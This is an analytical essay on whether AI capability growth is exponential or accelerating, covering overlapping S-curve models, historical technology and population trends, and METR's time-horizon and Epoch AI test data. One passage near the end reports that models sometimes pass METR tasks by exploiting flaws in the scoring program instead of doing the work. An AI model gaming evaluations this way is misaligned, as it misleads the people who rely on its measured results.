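When the gaps shrink, the total grows roughly as (16 − t)^(−2.4), which is hyperbolic. The model of self-improving software gives the same pattern when returns to research are about r = 1.7, because each doubling then takes 25% less time than the last. One possible reason for the gaps to shrink is therefore that AI speeds up AI research.

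The waves have to become narrower as well as closer together, so new methods must mature faster and arrive sooner. If the widths stayed fixed while infinitely many doubling waves converged on year 16, the formula would give infinity in year 0, because the early tails of the later waves would add up without limit. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a 1998 model by Coren called "logistic escalation", in which ever shorter and steeper logistic processes end in a singularity.

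Shrinking gaps between waves don't always lead to infinite growth by a finite date. If each wave is twice as high as the last and the gaps are 4 years, 2, 4/3, 1 and so on, the gaps have an infinite total, so growth is superexponential but never reaches infinity, much like Ord's equation dx/dt = x ln x. If the gaps double along with the heights, growth is linear. The total reaches 1, 3, 7 and 15 in years 0, 4, 12 and 28, rising by an average of half a unit a year over each gap. Ever larger breakthroughs can therefore produce only linear progress if each takes proportionately longer to find.

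Successive waves of growth can have an overall ceiling if they shrink. If each wave is half as tall as the last, their total never exceeds twice the height of the first. If the heights first rise and then fall, the sum of the waves can trace one large S curve. Marchetti and colleagues fitted four waves to the population of the United States and then drew a "superlogistic" curve through their midpoints, which levels off at about 390 million around 2100. They call the exercise "acrobatic" and concede that other fits are equally good.

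### Multiplying waves

Methods can also multiply each other's effects. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that this applies to language models, because training a model to reason step by step helps greatly if the base model is strong but little otherwise. They therefore treat capability as the product of base ability and reasoning.

But a product of plain logistic curves can never accelerate in percentage terms. Let f = f₁f₂…f_k, where factor i has growth constant rᵢ and ceiling Kᵢ. Percentage growth rates add when quantities multiply, so

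(df/dt)/f = Σ (dfᵢ/dt)/fᵢ = Σ rᵢ(1 − fᵢ/Kᵢ).

Every fᵢ rises throughout, so every term on the right falls, and their sum falls too.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a special case, in which k such factors have growth constants of 1 and evenly spaced midpoints. At first the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first midpoint and the last, its percentage growth rate falls in a nearly straight line from k to zero as one factor after another matures, and then the product levels off. They call this middle stretch "squared exponential growth", but it is slower than exponential because the squared term in their approximation is negative.

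The decline occurs because a plain logistic curve's percentage growth rate is highest at the start. In the formula, a method that nobody will invent for another ten years already raises the product at its full rate, and when the method becomes important, its contribution to the growth rate is falling.

A more natural factor stays near 1 until the method arrives and then rises to 1 + c. Its formula is

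g = 1 + c / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

The percentage growth rate of g starts near zero, rises to a peak and returns to zero. The peak rate is r(q − 1)/(q + 1), where q = √(1 + c). It occurs when g = q, which is halfway up the curve on a logarithmic scale. A method that eventually multiplies capability by 4 adds at most a third of r to the growth rate, while one that multiplies it by 100 adds up to 82% of r.

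The next table compares two products, each of two factors with r = 1 a year. In the first product, the factors are plain logistic curves, and one reaches half its ceiling in year 5 and the other in year 15. In the second, both factors rise from 1 to 100, and one passes 10 in year 5 and the other in year 15.

| Year | Growth rate, plain logistic factors | Growth rate, factors rising from 1 to 100 |
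|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With plain factors, the second method doesn't visibly change the steady decline in growth. With the other kind of factor, growth nearly stops in year 10 and then recovers completely. Both products level off after the last wave, but a new method can speed up progress only with the other kind of factor.

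A model that multiplies plain logistic curves can therefore only produce slowing percentage growth, whatever data it is fitted to. Ge and colleagues' regression doesn't have this restriction, because it multiplies a base curve by the sum of 1 and c times a reasoning curve. Their theorem uses a simplified model that omits the 1, among other things, so it doesn't establish that percentage growth in the regression model must also slow.

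When successive waves multiply capability instead of adding to it, the earlier cases apply to the logarithm of capability, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Waves that each multiply capability by ten at equal intervals produce equal steps on a logarithmic axis, so overall growth is exponential. If the intervals shrink, growth is superexponential. Someone who expects new methods to arrive at equal intervals, each "as big as the last", is therefore predicting linear growth if the methods add and exponential growth if they multiply.

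### Why another wave should come

None of these formulas explains why the next wave would arrive, so the analyst has to supply its date, height and width. Marchetti and colleagues admit that their method doesn't predict what will come next, and Jin and colleagues forecast that the current wave of AI will fade unless a fundamental innovation appears.

There are good reasons to expect further waves. When a leading method stalls, the reward for finding an alternative rises, and money and researchers move towards the search. The alternative may also be well under way by then. Marchetti and colleagues point out that a new logistic can begin while the previous one is still growing, if the invention comes early enough. Such overlap would hide each method's slowdown in the overall trend.

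Marketers used to ask Modis whether a competitor's powerful new product would upset his forecasts. He replied that competitors had launched such products many times during the years the data covered, so the forecasts already allowed for more of them. He was defending S curves, but his reasoning applies equally to an exponential trend in AI. If several new methods helped produce the trend, extending it means assuming that similar methods will keep coming, and a forecaster who expects the trend to break should explain why new methods would stop coming.

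Ge and colleagues read METR's exponential forecast as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep sustaining progress. They grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but see no guarantee of more. Higher rewards can prompt more searching for a new method, but they don't ensure that a good one exists or that anyone will find it soon. Jin and colleagues count three peaks and two troughs in the history of AI, so the field has had to wait for new methods before.

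The timing of the waves matters more when they are large. Suppose large waves arrive at random, once every four years on average. The chance of waiting more than eight years for the next one is e^(−2), or about 14%, and the chance of waiting more than twelve is 5%. If progress instead comes from small, independent improvements that average a hundred a year, the yearly number typically varies by only about 10%, and the trend looks smooth. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* predicts that innovations will vary so much in size and speed that they produce almost random fluctuations around a superexponential trend, rather than a regular staircase.

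There is therefore more reason to expect another wave than to expect one with the size and timing needed to keep growth exponential. A stall would attract effort however large the next improvement turned out to be, but exponential growth requires each wave to multiply the total by about as much as the last one did.

### The cost of extra waves

An exponential has two free parameters and a logistic curve has three. In the formula used by Jin and colleagues, each wave adds three parameters and the starting level adds one, so two waves need seven parameters, three need ten and four need thirteen. Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 leading models.

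*Two-parameter superposable S-curves* (2025) traces the idea of universal function approximation back to sums of S curves. Enough S curves, suitably placed, can add up to a curve as close as desired to any continuous curve over a finite period, so a good fit is poor evidence that separate waves exist. For example, *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) approximates the Gompertz curve with one logistic wave and then adds two more. The Gompertz curve itself has no separate waves; it is a lopsided S curve that rises smoothly to a single ceiling.

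Statisticians guard against this by penalizing each parameter. *Kinetics of Mycoprotein Production from Alternative Carbon Substrates* (2026), a study of microbial growth, uses the corrected Akaike information criterion to choose the number of waves. The criterion adds a penalty to a measure of the remaining error, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. The penalty is 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted parameters, including one for the size of the random errors. The table applies this formula to 15 points.

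| Curve | Parameters of the curve | Penalty | Cut in squared error needed to match the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 8.2 | None |
| One logistic | 3 | 12 | 1.3-fold |
| Two waves and a starting level | 7 | 40 | 8-fold |
| Three waves and a starting level | 10 | 110 | Nearly 900-fold |
| Four waves and a starting level | 13 | Infinite | Impossible |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they compare their model with METR's exponential. Their model fits more closely, but it also has more parameters, so they don't treat the comparison as rigorous.

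The newest wave is the hardest to estimate and matters most to a forecast. Modis reports from simulations that if the data cover about half of a single S curve, with 10% uncertainty on each point, the estimated ceiling has a 95% margin of error of ±20%. He also warns that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. To correct for this, he keeps the highest ceiling from several fits, yet his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. A wave that has just begun provides much less information, and if each wave is twice as high as the one before, the last wave supplies about half of the final total.

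Microbiologists have better grounds than AI forecasters for adding waves to a growth model. *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025) models microbes that use up one nutrient and then switch to another, with a separate S curve for each phase. The fit still needs extra conditions to keep the parameters identifiable, but an experimenter who has put two sugars in the flask has a reason to expect two waves before measuring any growth. An AI forecaster can likewise name some past methods, such as training models to reason, but cannot list future ones.

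## The record of older technologies and of world economic growth

AI forecasters have to guess the sequence of future methods, but for an older technology that sequence is already known, so anyone can measure the shape of the whole curve. Some of these curves end in a plateau, and many look roughly exponential over the decades with data. The best-known J curve is world population.

### Aircraft speed

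The official airspeed record began in 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 41 km/h. Propeller aircraft held the record until the Second World War, and jets have held it since.

| Period | Record at start and end (km/h) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 41 to 204 | 26% |
| 1913–1923 | 204 to 429 | 8% |
| 1923–1939 | 429 to 755 | 4% |
| 1945–1965 | 976 to 3,332 | 6.5% |
| 1965–1976 | 3,332 to 3,530 | 0.5% |
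| Since 1976 | 3,530 | 0% |

The first three rows look like a single S curve flattening out. Piston aircraft had little room for improvement by 1939, and the fastest one in 2017 flew only 13% faster than the 1939 record holder. Jets made speeds grow again, though more slowly than in the early years, and no third period of growth followed. In 1965, a forecaster with twenty years of jet records could have extended the trend to 1976 and predicted almost twice the speed that the Lockheed SR-71 reached that year, which is still the record.

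*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the plateau in the airspeed record partly to the limits of the last type of engine and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but the record covers only crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. The plateau therefore depends on which aircraft the record includes and on what governments would pay for, and a different definition of "airspeed" would give a different curve.

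### Computing hardware and Kurzweil's cascade

Computing is the standard example of progress that continued through a succession of technologies. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five kinds of device in turn: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. In Kurzweil's account, each kind of device reached its limits and another replaced it.

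Kurzweil's points bend upward on a logarithmic axis because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. He argues that growth accelerates because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next and because a technology that works attracts more money. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth kind of device to continue the growth.

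The upward bend has some independent support. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?*, also describes an industry that kept doubling for a century by inventing a way around each barrier, and he thought progress was speeding up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite two long-run studies that found superexponential improvement in computers, and suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

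The acceleration did not last. Epoch AI found that the speed per dollar of graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 doubled about every two and a half years, which is still exponential growth but slower than the pace Kurzweil reported in 2001. Hardware is therefore good evidence that a succession of methods can sustain exponential growth for a century, but weaker evidence for a lasting J-shaped curve.

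### Modis's reply

Kurzweil also relied on a much longer series, 28 milestones that Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. They run from the Big Bang through the origin of life and the invention of agriculture to DNA, nuclear energy and the internet. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same milestones.

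He assumes that all the milestones are about equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The added complexity is therefore inversely proportional to that time. A logistic curve and an exponential fit the accumulated complexity about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshoots. The logistic fit puts the 28th milestone, around 1990, almost exactly at the halfway mark.

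| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis measures time in milestones rather than years, so his exponential curve becomes a hyperbola when plotted against years, with the milestones clustering around 2022. He points out that all five of these milestones should have arrived by now and that none has.

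This is a fair point against the exponential fit but weak evidence for the logistic one. Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone, and people often recognise such events only decades later. The two curves differ visibly at only one data point. Estimating the ceiling from the first half of an S curve is also unreliable, as his own simulations showed. The series consists of turning points in cosmic and human history, so it can't show whether computing hardware is halfway up an S curve.

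### Trends in dozens of technologies

Airspeed and computing are famous because of how they turned out, which makes them a biased sample. To avoid this, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected every cost series they could find that met a few basic conditions. The series covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The researchers tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against the later data.

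In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, as e^(−mt). In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production x, as x^(−w). Of the formulas compared, Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was close behind. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two formulas' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

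Nagy and colleagues explain that Wright's law and Moore's law are so hard to separate because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law, in which cost falls as x^(-w), becomes Moore's law, in which cost falls as e^(-mt), with m = wg. An exponential trend over time may therefore depend on exponentially growing effort, and we can't tell from the trend alone what would happen if the effort levelled off. The same ambiguity affects AI, where spending and computing power have grown exponentially alongside capability.

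Forecasts were less accurate further into the future, but they were not useless. Nagy and colleagues used data on home solar power up to 2009 to predict a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison.

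Farmer and Lafond worked with a similar collection. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the starting point for later years. The forecast takes the latest cost and extends the average rate of the previous m years. If K is the typical size of the yearly surprises on a logarithmic scale, the expected squared error after τ years is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

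The first term in the last bracket comes from accumulating surprises, and the second from uncertainty about the underlying rate. For solar modules, costs fell about 10% a year and K was 0.15. Ten years of that trend would cut the cost by a factor of 2.7. With 33 years of data, the typical error on a ten-year forecast is a factor of about 1.75. With five years of data, it is about 3.2, which is larger than the predicted change. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of such hindcasts and found that the errors matched the theory well once they allowed for some correlation between one year's surprise and the next. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting pointless.

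They also found that fast-improving technologies are more erratic, with K at roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If AI capability behaved like one of these costs, a ten-year forecast based on seven years of data would typically miss by four or five years' growth, in either direction. Such a forecast would be consistent with either a marked slowdown or a marked acceleration.

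These studies provide limited evidence about the shape of growth, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their success rate therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving. Second, neither study tested an S curve. The hindcasts show that an exponential forecasts reasonably well over a decade or two, but not that it forecasts better than a logistic curve, and most of the series are too short to reveal a slow flattening.

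### AI winters and computer chess

AI methods have also stalled in the past. Funding and enthusiasm collapsed in periods known as AI winters, usually dated to about 1974–1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s. If capability had stalled too, any long-running measure of performance would have flattened during those periods.

Chess is one of the few tasks with such a measure. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played at an Elo rating of around 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. By 1983 the machine Belle had reached master level, a little above 2,200, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. By these approximate figures, ratings rose roughly 40 points a year both before and after 1983, with no obvious pause in either AI winter.

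The steady progress came largely from hardware. Chess programs get stronger when they can examine more positions, and general-purpose chips kept improving even when funding for AI research fell. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) tracks this dependence by estimating how the cost of the hardware needed to gain another 100 Elo points changed over time.

Chess is also a favourable choice because the second AI winter hit companies that sold expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which have no comparable rating. Chess ratings show that capability can keep improving through a funding slump if the inputs keep growing, but they aren't evidence that AI as a whole advanced steadily or that progress would continue through a slump that cut spending on chips.

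### The population hyperbola

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. N becomes infinite late in 2026, and they chose 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as a joke. The reasoning was serious. Crowding slows growth in many species, but people can communicate and cooperate, so more of them may make life easier for everyone and raise the growth rate. The typical error of the fit was about 7%.

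The formula did well for another thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its final date. But the growth rate had already peaked at a little over 2% a year in the late 1960s and then fallen, while the formula required it to keep rising.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
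|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | About 2% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% | About 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | About 1.2% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 26% | About 0.9% |

The total by itself still seemed to follow the hyperbola in 1994, a quarter of a century after the percentage growth rate began to fall.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) examines population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds exponential growth of roughly 0.04% a year until about 3000 BCE, followed by a slow acceleration. Around 1700, the speed of growth abruptly quadrupled and population moved onto a much steeper hyperbola, with a singularity at 2030. Yakovenko attributes this change to industrialisation and fossil fuels. On his evidence, von Foerster's curve, which was fitted to two millennia of data, describes only the last three centuries.

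Yakovenko says world population stopped following a hyperbola after 2000, but he judges this from a chart of 1/population, where recent decades lie close to zero and large errors look small. His fitted hyperbola already gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. He replaces it with a rounded curve that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, and its formula makes the decline mirror the rise. The peak is only 2% above the 2023 population, or between two and three years of growth at the recent rate. The rounded curve's good fit to the past is a weak reason to trust its forecast.

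The date of infinity was also less certain than the 5.5-year margin given by von Foerster's group suggested. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises from 0.99 to 1.17. Yakovenko cites a similar trade-off from an earlier study, in which dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 corresponded to exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A hyperbola can therefore fit a period of growth well even when its date of infinity is uncertain by decades.

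### Models of the world economy

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a clearer mechanism for hyperbolic growth. He assumed that technology determines how many people the land can feed, and that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea. A larger population then produces more ideas, which let the land feed more people, so the population's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Self-improving AI has the same feedback loop, with software in place of people.

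Kremer also ran a test that did not rely on ancient growth rates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the ranking by technology and population density followed the ranking by size, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania near the bottom. The sample is small, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, but the test supports the mechanism independently of the curve fit.

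In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson instead fitted two million years of world output with a combined curve made of three exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled roughly every 200,000 years during hunting, every 900 during farming and every ten during industry, so each mode grew on the order of a hundred times faster than the last. The growth rate is constant within a mode, so nearly all the acceleration happens at the transitions. Extrapolating from only two transitions, Hanson tentatively suggested that another mode might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

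David Roodman's 2020 model adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth. The shocks push growth above or below its expected path, and a shock in one period affects the next, so the model gives a range of futures rather than a single date. When he fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy's long-run path is unstable, not as a literal forecast. Growth since about 1970 has also been slower than the model predicts, just as population growth slowed relative to its earlier hyperbolic trend.

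### A hyperbola or a few steps

In Kremer's hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises slowly throughout the farming era, whereas in Hanson's model of successive exponential modes it stays constant until the next great transition and then jumps. Good data for 5000 BCE to 1500 CE would be enough to decide between them.

Such data don't exist. Population figures for most of that period are reconstructed from scattered evidence, and scholars disagree widely about them. Output figures are less reliable still, because they mostly multiply the population estimates by an assumed income close to subsistence. A series of world output before 1500 is therefore largely the population series again, and much of its smoothness comes from how researchers filled in the gaps. Yakovenko's results partly support each side, showing a slow rise before 1700 and a jump at that date.

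The modeler also chooses the number of growth modes. Three exponentials with freely chosen dates have more parameters than one hyperbola, so a closer fit would be weak evidence for them. A defender of the three-exponential model can answer that the transitions to farming and industry were real changes with known causes and were not added just to improve the fit.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* adds that a shift from one exponential mode to a faster one always looks superexponential while it is happening. On a logarithmic axis, the shift appears as an upward bend between two straight lines. An upward bend may therefore be the start of a hyperbola, the approach to a steeper straight line, or neither. Superexponential prices are common in financial markets, where they usually mark a bubble in which buyers follow one another. The essay expected outside investors to put large sums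 into AI once it became useful enough, which would bend the growth of inputs upward for a time without any self-improvement.

### How far the analogies reach

These histories give some support to forecasting, by default, that an existing trend will continue. Technologies that are improving exponentially tend to keep doing so for a decade or two, with forecast errors that grow in a known way. Official forecasters have also predicted plateaus too early in solar power and birth rates. But this default only covers a limited period, and it gives no reason to expect a trend to steepen.

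The case that new technologies will always replace stalled ones is weaker, because people choose the examples after seeing how they ended. Computing became a famous example because new devices kept arriving. Technologies whose successors never appeared have short data series and get little written about them. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the forecasts of breakthrough technologies in MIT's *Technology Review* to have been poor, so even informed observers have had trouble predicting the next breakthrough. Airspeed is a useful counterexample, since aircraft engineers had good reason to expect another engine.

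The most important difference from AI is that aircraft and solar panels did not do the research that improved them. Computers have helped engineers design chips for decades, but people did most of the thinking. These records therefore provide no evidence about what happens when a technology takes over its own research.

Human population is the only case here in which the growing quantity also did the research. It grew faster than exponentially for centuries, which is evidence that a feedback loop between growth and research can operate in practice. Its growth then slowed, though neither food nor ideas had run out. As people became richer they had fewer children, so more output no longer meant more researchers. AI developers can turn income directly into chips and additional AI researchers, so their growth need not slow for the same reason. The loop would still weaken if extra income stopped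 buying proportionately more research, whether because chips and power ran short or because investors held back.

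## Fitting accelerating curves to AI test results

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, or if a strong new method has replaced an older one, growth in test results should get faster. Analysts have looked for this mainly in METR's time horizons and in the ECI. Both series show progress speeding up around 2024, but neither shows a clear second speed-up since then among publicly released models.

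### From pass rates to a doubling time

METR needs two fits to get a doubling time. The first estimates each model's horizon. For any horizon h and steepness β, the success formula assigns a probability to each pass and fail on METR's tasks, and a computer searches for the h and β that make the actual results most probable. The tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems. METR (2026) weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts only four times as much as a family of one. To find the margin of error, METR redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times, repeating the fit each time.

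For the second fit, METR takes the models that set a record on release, plots the logarithms of their horizons against release date, and draws a straight line through the points. Its slope gives the doubling time, which in March 2025 was about seven months for models going back to 2019. METR also tried a hyperbola and a straight line through the horizons in hours, but this exponential matched the points much better than either. At that stage the data did not support a J curve steeper than an exponential.

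### How the start date and the tasks change the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 models. It kept the old estimates for the three oldest models, which it could not easily run again.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
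| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

If growth had been exponential throughout, the start date would make little difference. Instead, each later start gives a shorter doubling time on both sets of tasks, as it would if growth were faster than exponential. But each later start also leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gives no margin of error for the fits that begin in 2024. Quoting only the 89-day figure means relying on the steepest part of the series, which also has the fewest models.

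The size of the bend also depends on the tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes in November 2025. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Calculated from these three models alone, the doubling time fell mildly on the old tasks, from 6.7 months before GPT-4 to 5.6 months after it, and markedly on the new tasks, from 7.3 to 5.0 months. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it regards the new collection as better overall. Even so, a good part of the apparent acceleration appeared when METR changed the test.

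### A correction, and a shortage of hard tasks

In March 2026 METR fixed an error in the first of its two fits. The software had been penalising steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Over a two-year trend, a 20% cut to the final horizon would raise the doubling time only from 89 days to about 92, because the horizon doubles about eight times in that period and the cut removes a third of one doubling.

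METR's bigger problem was that it had few tasks left that the best models failed. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the latest jump was real or a statistical artefact.

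Small choices in the analysis had large effects at this end of the scale. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a handful of them. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The real failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

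METR's February 2026 progress report described the enlarged collection as "now nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

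That is about 110 days, between METR's January figures for models from 2023 and from 2024. As a rough check, the rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months each. Both estimates are imprecise because the tasks changed in between and Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. As reported, though, the November results continue the faster trend without steepening it further.

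### Objections to the time-horizon chart

Some criticisms of METR's chart concern how long the time horizons are, and others concern how fast they grow. Only criticism of the growth rate is relevant to the shape of the curve, because the doubling time would be the same even if every horizon were ten times too long.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to the 50% bar. He argues that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address it. He is right that the required success rate matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, METR's formula implies β = 1, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at about 50 minutes and the 99% horizon at about ten. Nobody has measured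 either, and METR says a reliable 99% figure would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

Requiring a higher success rate affects the trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. If β is much the same for every model, a higher requirement divides all the horizons by the same number and leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR found that one shared β predicted unseen results better than a separate β for each model, and that the 50% and 80% trends were very similar. At four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would then reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon. The lag could grow if models keep failing a small share of easy tasks for reasons unrelated to task length, as they do now.

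Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic even as software work, because a computer can score them all, mistakes rarely carry a penalty and no other person or AI agent is involved. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, which suggests that the growth isn't peculiar to software. But in every field, most of the evidence comes from tests with answers that are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A model with a benchmark horizon of a week should do far better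 than that on these tasks, so the benchmark level doesn't carry over to real work.

Marcus argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that human working time is a doubtful measure of difficulty. METR's results partly support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length therefore leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained.

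Witkin also objects that the task times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people. If they were slow by the same proportion on every task, the trend would be unaffected, but an error that grew with task length would bend the curve. METR suspects such an error. It estimates that four-fifths of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and in noisy data the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. A 60% cut at the end of two years' growth would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 106 days, which would weaken the acceleration but still be much faster than the seven-month trend.

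Cheating could distort the slope more. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to re-score them. Their decisions greatly affect the estimated horizon when the success curve is shallow. Suppose a model honestly solves 50% of twelve-hour tasks and passes another 10% by cheating. If reviewers count the cheating as failure, the model's horizon is 12 hours. If they count it as success, the horizon is 18 hours at β = 1 and nearly 24 hours at β = 0.6, which is close to the steepness that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6.

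If newer models cheat more than older ones, lenient scoring makes the curve too steep. Strict scoring can make it too shallow, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Companies might also train models on the tasks, about 15% of which are public. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies have competed to outdo each other on the chart. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks.

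### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

METR's chart is one series from one kind of task, so a better test of acceleration would use several measures. In April 2026 Epoch AI used four: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Others allowed a break in the line or fitted separate lines to two groups of models. The rest curved upward, some gently and the steepest as a hyperbola.

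Epoch AI judged the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did with technology costs. For the ECI, it started with scores up to June 2024, then added one model at a time, refitting the curves each time. It mainly compared the curves by their typical error over the following six months. It also dropped single models, or blocks of dates, to see whether the same curve still performed best.

Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. They arrived with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

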